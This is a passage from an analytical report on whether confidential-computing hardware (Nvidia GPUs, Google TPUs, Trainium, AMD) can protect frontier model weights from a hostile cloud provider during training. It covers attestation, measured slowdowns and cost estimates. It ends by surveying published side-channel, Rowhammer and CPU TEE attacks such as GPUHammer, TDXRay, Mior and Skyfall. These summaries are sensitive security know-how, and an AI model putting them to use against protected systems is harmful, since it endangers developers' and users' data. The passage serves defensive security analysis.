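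Attestation protects only developers that require it. Nvidia offers a development mode that leaves the performance counters on so that engineers can tune their programs. According to Nvidia's August release notes (2025), a GPU in this mode is already marked as ready for work, whereas in full confidential mode it waits until someone approves it. Attestation would reveal that a GPU is in development mode, but a developer that skipped the check might not notice.

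An attestation report also covers only the moment when the hardware signed it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up, while the release notes recommend repeating it regularly. Regular attestation is better for a training run that lasts months.

### What the hardware guarantees

Confidential computing is designed to prevent an attacker from reading the code and data in the trusted execution environment (confidentiality) or changing them without detection (integrity). In a training run, integrity would stop an administrator from secretly altering the weights or training code in memory, a change the developer might otherwise discover much later or never.

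In Nertney and Mandakolathur's design, both promises hold against an attacker who controls the host's software, including the hypervisor, and who may try to install outdated firmware or replay old messages. The design also covers "basic physical attacks", such as attaching a recording device to the PCIe link or the CPU's memory, but excludes sophisticated ones. Gu and colleagues give the example of opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside, which is difficult and may well destroy the chip.

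The design is therefore meant to protect against an administrator with full rights on the server and an intruder who has taken over the management plane. If a court orders the provider to hand over a tenant's memory, the provider should be able to produce only encrypted data. The design only partly covers Habryka's scenario, in which an executive gives a skilled team unlimited time with the hardware. It should stop the team's easier methods, but Nvidia does not promise that it will stop the harder ones.

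Confidential computing does not stop the provider from refusing to start a job, disconnecting the network or cutting the power. Nertney and Mandakolathur leave these actions out of scope, which is reasonable because no chip can prevent its owner from turning it off. The keys disappear when the GPU resets, so an interruption should not expose the weights, but a developer that depends on one provider can still lose weeks of work.

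Confidential computing also does not protect a developer from flaws in its own software. Attestation identifies the code that is running but does not show whether that code is safe. If the developer has approved a model server with a flaw that lets users download its files, the server will pass every check while it leaks the weights. Nvidia says its design does not cover application flaws, network connections between applications, or storage outside the TEE. A checkpoint is therefore safe on the provider's disks only if the developer's software encrypts it before it leaves the TEE.

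The hardware does not hide how much data moves, when it moves or how much power the machine draws. Encryption of the kind Nvidia uses leaves a message almost exactly as long as it was. In the example, a provider that sees 60 gigabytes go to the GPU and guesses that each weight takes 2 bytes can work out the size of the model:

60 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ 2 bytes per weight = 30 × 10⁹ weights

The developer could pad the file to make this estimate less reliable, but it can do little to hide its power use. Disabling the performance counters removes one source of finer detail. Nvidia acknowledges in its terms that "no technology is absolutely secure".

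### What outsiders could establish

Nvidia publishes overviews of its confidential computing design but few details, and most of the firmware is closed-source. Gu and colleagues, who work at IBM Research and Ohio State University, set out to reconstruct how the system works and test whether data stays protected on its way between the CPU and the GPU. They added monitoring code to Nvidia's open-source drivers, intercepted calls to the encryption library and compared the results with Nvidia's patents and talks. They tested only one of their machine's eight H100s because Nvidia's software did not yet support confidential computing across several GPUs on that machine.

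Nvidia engineers said in a talk that one security processor in the GPU handles attestation, but the company's patents describe another doing it. Gu and colleagues could not determine exactly how the two processors divide the work, but they point out that this doesn't affect security because both are inside the protected area.

Gu and colleagues tested the barrier that stops the host from reading the GPU's control registers, the small stores that hold its settings. They read about 4.2 million locations with confidential mode off and again with it on. The share that returned actual values fell from 7.94% to 0.02% (1,042 locations), and 99.78% returned zero with the mode on. This is good evidence that the barrier works. Some registers have to stay open so that the provider can manage the GPU, but Nvidia has not documented what most of the registers do, and the researchers ask it to explain why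 these 1,042 locations are exposed.

They then examined six routes by which data crosses between the CPU and the GPU.

| Route | What it carries | What the host could still learn or affect |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands | Instructions to the GPU's control processor | Readable headers reveal activity, and changing them might repeat, reorder or drop commands |
| Control-processor transfers | Blocks of memory | Timing gives some indication of size |
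| Fault reports | Details of memory errors | When an error occurs |
| Unified memory | Data that moves automatically between CPU and GPU | One set-up channel has exposed queues, though its commands are signed |
| Memory wiping | Orders to erase old data | When wiping occurs, and possibly the signal that it has finished |
| CUDA | The developer's programs, data and weights | Unknown |

Gu and colleagues saw the readable headers by inspecting memory from the hypervisor, but their claim that interference is possible rests mostly on reasoning. They did not report recovering a tenant's data by any of these routes. The contents of the commands and transfers they could examine were encrypted wherever secrecy mattered. The weaknesses were in the surrounding information, and they trace them to older parts of Nvidia's software that its engineers have to adapt one at a time. They reported the weaknesses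 to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the headers and making the timing less informative.

The last row of the table matters most to a developer because it covers the route the weights take, through CUDA, Nvidia's platform for running programs on GPUs. CUDA's main components are closed-source, so Gu and colleagues could watch it fetch the right keys and call the encryption library, but could not confirm that it protected everything it should. They describe their account of this route as "reasoned speculation". Nothing they found suggests that the weights cross the link unencrypted. But the study does not provide an independent check of this part of the system, and a developer would need Nvidia's cooperation to arrange one.

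Gu and colleagues tested Hopper GPUs with driver versions 550 and 570. They did not test later generations or the links between GPUs.

### Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin

The H100's original confidential computing mode protects one GPU per virtual machine. A large model needs many GPUs, which exchange data over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between them, so the usefulness of confidential computing depends heavily on how well data is protected on that link.

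Hopper later gained a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic readable. A reply in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode* confirms that a physical attack could compromise this data, but adds that the equipment to decode NVLink may be hard to obtain because the technology is proprietary. That difficulty offers some protection against a curious technician, but much less against a well-funded team. As of Nvidia's August 2025 release notes, the mode also could not replace its encryption keys during a job, so a developer that wanted new keys had to restart the virtual machine.

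The next generation, Blackwell, has dedicated circuits for encrypting NVLink. Nvidia documented this feature before its software fully supported it. In August 2025 Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode that protected up to eight GPUs with encrypted NVLink, but the release notes from the same month listed a temporary limit of one GPU per virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who could not get the feature to work learned that it would come in a later release. The user later reported running eight B200 GPUs with full NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. Nvidia now lists the feature for the B200 and the B300. A developer should check the release notes for its exact driver before relying on a white paper.

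Blackwell's hardware can directly encrypt PCIe traffic between the GPU and CPU, which would make bounce buffers unnecessary, but this requires a compatible CPU and new software. Gu and colleagues found that both Hopper and Blackwell still used bounce buffers with the 590 driver. Linux added initial support for direct PCIe encryption in February 2026.

Vera Rubin, the newest generation, extends the protection from a server to a rack. Nvidia describes the Vera Rubin NVL72 as a single security domain of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, and VentureBeat reported that it encrypts every bus, including all of the NVLink network. Nvidia says the platform is in full production. Attestation is harder at this scale because a verifier must establish that dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches are all genuine and belong to the same system. The programme of CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference, listed a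 June talk on this problem.

| Product | CPU-GPU link | GPU-to-GPU links | GPU memory | Largest protected group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single-GPU mode | Encrypted | Not used | Closed to the host, not encrypted | 1 GPU |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encrypted | Not encrypted | Closed to the host, not encrypted | 8 GPUs |
| Blackwell B200 and B300 | Encrypted | Encrypted | Closed to the host, apparently not encrypted | 8 GPUs |
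| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Encrypted | Not used | Encrypted | 1 GPU, as of August 2025 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted | Encrypted | "Protected", with no clear statement on encryption | 72 GPUs |

Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts its memory. Verda, a cloud provider, tells customers of its confidential computing service that "GPU memory is encrypted", and some of Nvidia's marketing refers loosely to memory encryption. Nertney and Mandakolathur mention keys that encrypt and decrypt "the virtual machine and GPU memories", which could mean either the stored data or the data in transfer.

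Nvidia's release notes state that traffic between the GPU and its external memory is encrypted on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card for ordinary servers. The entry for the B200 describes the same confidential mode in almost the same words but omits that statement.

The two Blackwell products probably differ because of how they are built. The RTX card's memory chips are outside the processor's package, where someone could tap the wiring between them. The B200's memory is inside the package, as it is on the H100, where Nvidia left it unencrypted because it considered that position safe from common tools. Nvidia does not appear to have stated outright that the B200's memory is also unencrypted, but this is by far the most likely reading. A developer that trains on B200s should therefore assume that its weights are readable inside the package.

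In either case the provider's software cannot read the memory, because the GPU blocks the request. Encryption would help against someone with physical access to the memory's wiring.

Nvidia's first designs were also a poor fit for frontier developers because they required a virtual machine, and these developers generally rent bare-metal servers. Nvidia now offers AI labs a "Confidential Bare-Metal" option, in which the developer operates and verifies a dedicated machine and the provider stays outside the trusted boundary. Nvidia also reports that Dell and SpaceXAI, the business behind Grok, use its confidential computing on Blackwell to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. SpaceX thus has a use for this protection when its own model runs on other companies' machines, but it does not appear to have said whether Anthropic can use the same protection at the Colossus sites.

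### A design that assumes a hostile provider

The hardware protects a model only as part of a larger system that stores the weights, checks the machines and builds the software. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a paper by Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs, describes such a system for running a finished model. The system is meant to protect the developer's weights and the users' prompts even if whoever operates the machines is hostile and controls everything outside the TEE. Both stay encrypted until they are inside it.

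The model runs in a TEE that covers the CPU and, where possible, the accelerator (a GPU or similar chip). A provisioning system stores the weights encrypted and releases the key only to a machine that has passed attestation. The design also includes a secure environment for building the software that runs inside the TEE. Attestation compares the running software with a fingerprint that the developer has approved, so anyone who can tamper with the build can get a malicious program approved, and it will then pass every later check.

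Some accelerators have no TEE. For these, the paper's fallback is to put the accelerator behind a protected CPU environment, which receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them and controls what reaches the accelerator. The CPU's attestation then has to cover the whole arrangement. This is considerably better than leaving the accelerator open to the provider's ordinary software, but the weights are readable once they leave the CPU, so someone who can tap the connection or reach the accelerator another way may be able to copy them. The fallback therefore depends more on guards, locked racks and trustworthy technicians, whom the provider usually employs, so it partly gives up the assumption that the provider is hostile. This matters to Anthropic because it rents chips from several makers whose protections differ.

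The paper describes a design that Anthropic presented as research, not as an account of how it serves Claude. It covers inference, which is easier to protect than training. An inference service can hold one fixed set of weights and send out only answers, while a training run constantly changes the weights, exchanges them among many machines and writes complete copies to storage.

### RAND's conditions for SL4

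RAND calls for confidential computing at SL4, the level aimed at leading state agencies, and sets three conditions:

- The TEE must have protection against physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights must originate inside the TEE and never leave it.
- The TEE must run only code that the developer has specified in advance, audited and signed.

Judging by Nvidia's documents, no current product meets all of these. The clearest shortfall is protection against physical attacks. Blackwell and Vera Rubin improve on Hopper by encrypting the links between GPUs, so a device recording traffic on those links should capture nothing useful. But Nvidia puts sophisticated physical attacks outside the scope of its Hopper and Blackwell design, and does not claim in its public description of Vera Rubin that it resists them. A leading state agency would probably attempt such attacks if it had access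 to the building. The GPU also depends on the CPU's protections, which researchers have broken several times.

The condition on keys concerns how a developer uses the hardware more than the hardware itself. In Nvidia's standard procedure, a key service outside the TEE holds the key and sends it in, as in the example of the 60-gigabyte model. Someone who broke into the key service could take the key without attacking a GPU. A developer could instead have the TEE create the key, but several attested machines would have to share it among themselves, because if only one machine held it, a hardware failure would make every checkpoint unreadable. The developer would also have to keep the weights inside TEEs from the start of training, because an attacker could steal an unprotected copy without needing the key. Nvidia's products permit this arrangement but do not provide it ready-made.

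Among RAND's criteria, current products come closest to meeting the one for signed code. The GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and a developer can set its key service to refuse any virtual machine whose software it has not approved. Auditing is harder because much of the firmware and the central parts of CUDA are closed. The developer can audit its own code, but for the closed parts it must rely on Nvidia's word or whatever access Nvidia grants. RAND also had in mind code that decrypts the weights, runs the model and outputs only the response. Training code, however, has to output checkpoints, and engineers change it often during a run. Each change needs a new audit and a new approved fingerprint, so a developer in a hurry will be tempted to approve changes without reviewing them closely.

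## Whether a frontier training run fits inside a protected environment

On current Nvidia hardware, a protected environment can cover a server of eight GPUs, or a rack of 72 in the newest generation. A frontier training run needs tens of thousands of GPUs to work as one machine. Whether it can be protected therefore depends mostly on what happens to data as it moves from one protected server or rack to another.

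### Why training is harder to protect than inference

A company that serves a finished model can run many separate copies, each on a few GPUs that exchange little data with the other copies. In training, all the GPUs update one model together and have to combine their gradients at every step, so a delay on one link can hold up the whole run.

A common way to combine gradients is the ring all-reduce. The GPUs pass pieces of the gradient around a circle, each adding its own contribution, and then pass the totals around again. With n GPUs, each of the two passes takes n − 1 steps. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, point out that in a protected system every GPU must encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives at each step:

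2 passes × (n − 1) steps × 2 operations = 4(n − 1) operations per exchange

Training software usually starts many of these exchanges within one training step, so that it can send the gradients for one part of the model while computing the next. On four GPUs, the small image model ResNet-50 needs 5 exchanges (60 operations), while GPT-2-XL, a language model from 2019, needs 142 (1,704 operations). Although splitting the work this way speeds up training on an ordinary cluster, it slows training on an encrypted one.

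Checkpoints also have to leave the protected environment. The transfer should be quick. If 1,000 GPUs split the 12-terabyte checkpoint of a trillion-weight model, each has 12 gigabytes to write. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured about 10 gigabytes a second between a protected GPU and its CPU, so this would take little more than a second. Protecting the checkpoint afterwards is harder, because the developer's staff test it, compare it with earlier ones and sometimes start new runs from it, and every machine that opens it needs the same protection.

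Repairs are frequent. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped nearly eight times a day. A replacement GPU has to pass attestation before it receives any secrets, and Nvidia's *Supported Platforms*, draft documentation for protected containers, requires all the GPUs in a server to belong to one protected virtual machine. Replacing one GPU therefore probably means restarting the environment for all eight GPUs in the server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how long start-up and attestation take. If start-up and attestation delayed the whole run by an extra ten minutes at each stop, eight stops a day would waste 80 minutes, or 5% to 6% of the run's time. One extra minute per stop would waste about half a percent.

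Engineers also need to find out why a run has slowed down or started producing bad results. Confidential mode turns off the performance counters and the usual tools for this. Nvidia's profiler stops tracing the GPU, and the standard timers can return negative values. A debug mode restores some of the detail but slows the machine. The developer's engineers can still log in to their own virtual machine and measure the speed of whole training steps. They can also try to reproduce a fault on a small, unprotected model, though some faults appear only at full scale.

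### Measured slowdowns

Nvidia advertises confidential computing at "up to 98%" of normal performance. This figure is for inference, not training. Nvidia tested one model, Qwen3.5-397B, on its B300 hardware in 14 combinations of load and prompt length. Confidential computing reduced throughput (work done per second) by 1.0% to 7.5%, and by 2% or less in only two of the 14 combinations.

Other researchers have measured similar and much larger losses for inference. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) found that H100 GPUs lost 4–8% of their throughput and that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. They also ran Llama 2 models entirely on protected Intel CPUs and generally lost less than 10%. Spreading a model over two CPUs in the same server raised the loss with Intel's TDX to 12–24%, partly because the hardware encrypts whatever passes between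 them.

*EnclaveX* (2026) reports a far higher overhead of 35–63% for inference on a single H200. Software may explain much of the difference. Asad and Grunseid lost 34–39% on one B200 with an unmodified inference program, because confidential mode made the GPU wait while each new token was copied back to the CPU. A modified program that did the copying in the background lost only about 1% in most tests on another model. Asad and Grunseid used different hardware and software from *EnclaveX*, so software is only a likely explanation.

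Asad and Grunseid's benchmark is also the best available evidence on training. They trained two models on one server with eight B200s, with protection on and off, and changed nothing else:

| Training run | Time per step, unprotected | Time per step, protected | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41-billion-weight model, 16-bit numbers | 13.95 s | 15.8 s | 13% |
| Mixture-of-experts model, about 43 billion weights | 2.16 s | 2.40 s | 11% |
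| 41-billion-weight model, 8-bit numbers | 14.5 s | 18.0 s | 24% |

(A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its weights for each token.) The paper's headline range of 10–13% leaves out the 8-bit run's 24%. Asad and Grunseid attribute the higher figure to 8-bit arithmetic, which shortens the computing but not the communication, so encryption takes up a larger share of a shorter step. But the 8-bit step was longer than the 16-bit one even without protection, which suggests that the 8-bit set-up was poorly tuned. The 24% is therefore a weak guide to what a frontier developer would lose.

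The extra time came from communication between the GPUs, while the arithmetic ran at full speed. In a separate test on four GPUs, encryption cut the speed of an all-reduce from 185 to 156 gigabytes a second, a drop of about 16%, although the paper gives it as 10%. Small messages took about four times as long to arrive.

Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low numbers, but the paired design is sound and they publish the unflattering results too. The small size of the test is a bigger limitation. In the 41-billion-weight runs, all eight GPUs held parts of a single copy of the model. A frontier run has many copies on different servers and must average their gradients over the network, which these runs did not do.

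Lee and colleagues did study the averaging of gradients, and their results look much worse. With four GPUs, a training step took 8.68 times as long on average across six models, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. With eight GPUs, the average was about 16 times as long. These figures don't show how much protection slows training today, because Nvidia had not released the drivers for protected training on several GPUs, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software and ran it on the GPUs. Their results came within 16% of those from a real H100, but that test used one GPU, so it could not check the links between GPUs, which Blackwell encrypts in hardware.

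GPT-2-XL was also close to a worst case, because each GPU processed only one example at a time, so it had little computing to do between exchanges. Combining the gradients into 9 large transfers instead of 145 smaller ones cut the slowdown on four GPUs from 41.6 times to about 3 times. In a test on two GPUs that split the model's weights between them, which is closer to how developers train large models, a training step took 21% longer. The finding most likely to hold on newer hardware is that sending data in many small encrypted messages takes far longer than sending it in a few large ones.

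| Study | Hardware | Workload | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 server | Inference | 1.0–7.5% less throughput |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Inference | 4–8% less throughput |
| *EnclaveX* | One H200 | Inference | 35–63% overhead |
| Asad and Grunseid | One to eight B200s | Inference, well configured | Up to about 3% less throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | Steps 11–24% longer |
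| Lee and colleagues | Four GPUs, with emulated encryption | Training | Steps 8.68 times as long on average |

### Beyond one server

In an ordinary cluster, a network card can read and write a GPU's memory directly, a feature Nvidia calls GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks it. Data for another server has to go from the GPU to its CPU, across the network to the other server's CPU, and then to that server's GPU. The steps between CPU and GPU use the slow encrypted channel that connects them.

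A rough sum shows why this matters. Suppose that 64 GPUs hold one copy of a trillion-weight model and that many other groups of 64 hold further copies. The gradients take up 2 terabytes, so each GPU is responsible for about 31 gigabytes, and a ring all-reduce makes it send roughly twice that. Many clusters give each GPU a network card that can carry 50 gigabytes a second. The protected route carries about 10:

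62 gigabytes ÷ 50 gigabytes per second ≈ 1.2 seconds

62 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per second ≈ 6.2 seconds

Developers can hide some of this time by computing while the data moves, but six seconds is much harder to hide than one. The calculation is only illustrative, and it probably understates the time the protected route takes because it ignores any extra work for the CPUs. Lee and colleagues expect encryption on the CPU to become the main bottleneck beyond one server, but neither they nor Asad and Grunseid measured it. No one appears to have published measurements of protected training across more than one server.

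A newer standard, TDISP, could let the GPU and the network card exchange data directly by bringing both into the protected environment. The hardware and drivers that Asad and Grunseid tested did not yet support it.

Vera Rubin's protected rack holds nine times as many GPUs as a Blackwell server, which should keep much more of the traffic on fast encrypted links. The rack is still a small part of a large cluster. Nvidia is planning an installation with a company called Noetra that would have 27,500 Rubin GPUs, enough to fill about 382 racks. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes separate Ethernet switches that carry traffic between racks.

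It is unclear what support for confidential computing (CC) Nvidia offers between racks. The summary of the June talk by Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) on attesting a whole rack mentions a "multi-node solution for CC" but does not describe its design, maximum size or speed. The engineers list unsolved problems, including how to stop an attacker from substituting a device or relaying another device's answers.

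### What a slowdown would cost

Take a developer that pays $1.25 billion a month, the initial full price in Anthropic's contract with SpaceX, and suppose that it uses all the capacity for training:

$1.25 billion × 2% = $25 million a month

$1.25 billion × 10% = $125 million a month

The first line roughly matches Nvidia's advertised figure for inference, and the second is close to the better training results on a single B200 server. Both are illustrations, since nobody appears to have published the loss for a whole cluster.

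A 10% loss of throughput would cost about $375 million over a 90-day run. It would also extend the run to 100 days, which could matter more than the money to a company racing its competitors. If a developer thought the theft of a model would cost it $10 billion, the protection would pay for itself only if it lowered the chance of theft by at least about 4 percentage points. A developer that seriously distrusts its provider could plausibly expect a reduction that large, but the protection is hard to justify for one that considers theft by the provider very unlikely.

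### Coverage by chip maker

Around the start of 2026, elsiejang1's survey in *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads* found that Nvidia's GPUs appeared to be the only accelerators with on-chip confidential computing. A Google representative had confirmed at an October 2025 workshop that TPUs did not yet support it.

Google has since announced a protected TPU system in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 9 November 2026). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, the TPU 8tx combines the accelerator from Google's TPU 8t training system with AMD server CPUs. AMD's SEV technology checks each TPU's identity and security settings before giving it access to protected memory. AMD says weights stay encrypted in the CPU's memory and in transit, while the TPU relies on hardware isolation during computation. Google claims a "near-zero" performance penalty,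 but TechRadar noted that key security details remained unpublished.

The 8tx is not meant for frontier training. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes it as a system for confidential inference that also suits "small-scale training", and in mid-November still listed it as "coming soon". The same page offers the 8t for large-scale training in groups of 9,600 chips but does not mention confidential computing for it. Because both systems use the same accelerator, Google may be able to extend the protection to larger runs without designing a new chip, but it has not said it will. Google Cloud's *Supported configurations* states that the TPUs customers can already rent cannot be attached to its confidential virtual machines.

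Amazon's Trainium and AMD's Instinct chips had weaker protection in elsiejang1's survey, though either company may have changed its products since. Amazon isolates Trainium machines with Nitro and can verify their software before releasing the weights, but the survey found no memory encryption on the chip. Nvidia's H100 does not encrypt its memory either, but it has a protected mode that a remote customer can verify, which is the more important difference. An Instinct GPU can have an encrypted connection to a protected AMD CPU but has no protected region itself, so its security depends heavily on the CPU and the link.

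| Accelerator | Protection | Largest protected group or intended use | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 and B300 | On the GPU, with encrypted links | 8 GPUs | 2026 |
| Nvidia Vera Rubin NVL72 | Across the rack | 72 GPUs, with nothing specific published for several racks | 2026 |
| Google TPU 8tx | Extended from a protected AMD CPU | Inference and small-scale training | November 2026, not yet on sale |
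| Google TPU 8t | None listed | Large-scale training | November 2026, not yet on sale |
| Amazon Trainium | Nitro isolation and software checks | No protected mode on the chip found | Early 2026 |
| AMD Instinct | Encrypted link to a protected CPU | No protected region on the GPU | Early 2026 |

A provider may also offer less than the chip maker supports. Google Cloud's *Release notes* for 7 August 2026 announced the general release of a confidential machine with a single RTX PRO 6000, which is useful for serving a modest model but not for frontier training.

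Frontier developers use several of these chips, and as elsiejang1 points out, weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Nvidia GPUs, TPUs and Trainium, and TechTarget's *New Google TPUs multiply AI infrastructure efficiency* reported a deal with Amazon in April for 5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity to train and deploy Claude on Trainium. OpenAI has announced deals to use AMD and Broadcom chips alongside its Nvidia GPUs.

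The rule applies to each model separately. If a developer trains an unreleased model entirely on protected GPUs, less protected chips elsewhere in its fleet do not expose it. The model is exposed when the developer copies it to those chips, which it will want to do once it has millions of customers to serve.

### Whether any developer trains this way

elsiejang1's survey of public statements by frontier developers covers goals and designs. It includes no statement by a company that it trains a frontier model inside a protected environment. In a May 2024 article on secure infrastructure, OpenAI called for extending confidential computing from CPUs to accelerators. That same month, Google DeepMind listed "TPUs with confidential compute capabilities" in its first Frontier Safety Framework, among the measures for its highest security level, which roughly corresponds to SL5. Anthropic's paper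 with Pattern Labs covers inference.

That is weak evidence that none does, because elsiejang1 was comparing chips and developers keep much of their security private. The hardware is better evidence. A large run on TPUs or Trainium almost certainly lacked this protection, because neither chip offered it to customers, and one on Blackwell GPUs would have had to use the slow route between servers. A developer and its provider could have privately built their own protection, but they would have had to solve problems that Nvidia's engineers still describe as open.

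Smaller jobs, such as fine-tuning a model or testing a checkpoint, already fit on one protected server or rack. Fine-tuning there would protect the changes the developer makes at that stage, but the provider may already have had access to the original weights for months during the main run.

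## Published side-channel and physical attacks

Even if a developer could fit a whole training run inside protected hardware, the model's weights would be safe only if that hardware withstood attack. The many published attacks on such hardware fall into four broad kinds.

A side channel is an unintended signal, such as timing, power use or memory traffic, from which someone can infer protected information even when the hardware works as designed. A software flaw is a mistake in code that lets someone do what the system's rules forbid, and the maker can usually fix it with an update. In a fault attack, someone disturbs the hardware until it makes an error, such as flipping a stored bit from 0 to 1, so the immediate danger is altered data. Physical interception means attaching equipment to the wires that carry data between chips. Some attacks combine several of these.

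For a developer, the access an attack requires matters more than the technique it uses. Some attacks need only an account on the same machine, some need control of the machine's underlying software, and others need access to the hardware. A provider normally controls both the underlying software and the hardware, so an attack that is very hard for an outsider may be much easier for one of the provider's employees.

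### Attacks from another account

Most early research on GPU side channels assumed that two customers shared a server. In *Invisible Probe* (2021), Tan and colleagues measured delays on a shared PCIe connection to infer which machine-learning model a GPU was running. *Spy in the GPU-box* (2023), by Dutta and colleagues, showed that a program on one GPU could learn about the work on another through the NVLink connection between them. *NVBleed* (2025) found similar leakage between virtual machines on Google's cloud. These attacks identified programs or parts of a model's design, but did not recover the weights of a large model. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes defending against theft from GPU memory by disguising how the model is laid out there.

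Newer hardware has added more shared parts. In October, *PAGE404* (2026) examined Nvidia's GH200, which joins a CPU and a GPU closely enough for them to use each other's memory. Nvidia lets a provider divide one GPU into partitions for different customers. The researchers could tell ten programs apart from a neighbouring partition with 94% accuracy when the programs used memory shared by the CPU and GPU. They could also learn about a customer's CPU work when that customer ran nothing on the GPU. Nvidia acknowledged their report. In November, *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) described another timing signal, between separate GPUs that share a server's main memory.

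A neighbour can also corrupt another user's data without reading it. Memory cells are so close together that accessing one row repeatedly can flip bits in the rows beside it, an effect called Rowhammer. In July 2025, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar at the University of Toronto published *GPUHammer*, the first demonstration on GPU memory. On an Nvidia A6000 workstation card, they flipped a single bit in another user's model and cut its accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. One bit can do this much harm because some bits in a number set its scale. In a common 16-bit format, flipping the highest of these can multiply a weight by 65,536, which turns 0.01 into about 655.

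Nvidia urged customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). Error-correcting memory stores extra bits to detect and repair small errors, but this can slow inference on the A6000 by up to 10%. Two further attacks, GeForge and GDDRHammer, followed in April 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, testers found most of 25 cards with GDDR6 memory vulnerable, and GeForge could give an attacker access to the computer's main memory.

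The Toronto group, joined by Rajeev, then defeated the error correction. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* describes how an ordinary program took full control of the host computer on four of Nvidia's older workstation cards with error correction turned on. CyberInsider (2026) reported that the researchers told Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS in advance, starting with Nvidia on 29 April. Nvidia issued a security notice on 21 August, four days before the paper came out.

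These results probably don't threaten a frontier training run directly. All the vulnerable cards use GDDR6, while the H100 and B200 use high-bandwidth memory, and no published attack appears to have flipped bits on either GPU. A developer that rents whole servers also doesn't share its GPUs with other customers. Still, TechSpot noted that Nvidia's 2025 advice to enable error correction covered its Hopper and Blackwell data-centre GPUs, and GPUThor shows that a vendor's recommended defence can fail within about a year.

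### Attacks by whoever runs the host

Confidential computing is supposed to withstand a hostile provider that controls the hypervisor. In 2026, researchers found several ways for such a provider to get around Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, the CPU protections that a confidential GPU relies on.

*TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh et al., 2026) showed that a host can track which parts of memory a TDX virtual machine uses, though it cannot read the contents. The researchers used this to reconstruct what users typed to a language model. Before a model processes a prompt, a program called a tokenizer looks up each word or part of a word in a table, and the pattern of lookups reveals the text. The tokenizer runs on the CPU, so protecting the GPU does not prevent the attack. The attack worked on three generations of Intel server processors. It recovered prompts and, in a standard benchmark, an encryption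 key, but it did not recover model weights.

Hornetz and colleagues notified Intel in November 2025, along with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and other companies that rely on confidential computing for private inference. Intel replied in its April notice, *TDXRay* (2026), that customers could prevent such attacks by following its guidance on writing software. AMD, in a notice also titled *TDXRay*, classed the techniques as known and outside SEV-SNP's threat model, the list of attacks it is meant to resist. The researchers object that this shifts the burden to application developers, who lack practical tools for finding such leaks. They built a tokenizer whose memory use does not depend on the text, and found its overhead acceptable.

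*Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026), a review by Google and Intel, found five software vulnerabilities. The most serious let a host take over a protected virtual machine completely, because the machine could become open to debugging while the provider moved it to another server. The other four could leak memory belonging to TDX's trusted software. Intel distributed fixes between September and December 2025, before the public disclosure in February 2026. It also planned to update its attestation service so that customers could check whether a provider had installed them.

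AMD's problems in November were more serious for attestation. *Mior* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes an attack that interferes with the processor while it sets up SEV-SNP, so that some of its protections never take effect. The host can then read and change a protected virtual machine's memory, and make a malicious virtual machine's attestation report describe a harmless machine. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that reading and writing memory worked in all 1,000 attempts. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the server's start-up firmware, as well as an attached device such as a graphics card, all of which a provider has. The researchers tested only one processor, from AMD's current generation, but consider the two previous generations potentially affected.

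Skyfall, an attack developed by a team from ETH Zurich and Google, exploits data that AMD processors leave behind in a cache. According to *SKYFALL*, a host can recover parts of a protected virtual machine's state. The researchers extracted a disk-encryption key, though they had altered the test machine to pause at a convenient moment. They say a real attacker could use an existing technique instead. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists fixes for Skyfall and Mior dated 12 August, but planned to give server makers the complete firmware only in November and December, respectively. A tenant usually has to wait for its provider to install such updates.

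Mior follows two other attacks on the start-up of SEV-SNP by some of the same researchers. A separate AMD bulletin, *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access*, describes how a hostile hypervisor could make the chip's security processor use outdated data and lose a tenant's recent changes. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) used software alone to extract a root secret from AMD's older Milan processors. AMD derives each chip's attestation keys from that secret and the firmware version. Anyone with the secret could therefore sign a report listing newer firmware than the machine is running, which makes a version check much less useful.

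These CPU flaws matter for GPUs because the virtual machine holds the developer's code and data before they reach the GPU. Gu and colleagues conclude that any compromise of the virtual machine effectively undermines the GPU's protection too. None of the CPU attacks breaks the barrier inside an Nvidia GPU, but an attacker who controls the virtual machine may be able to access the code and data without breaking it.

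### Attacks on the memory wiring

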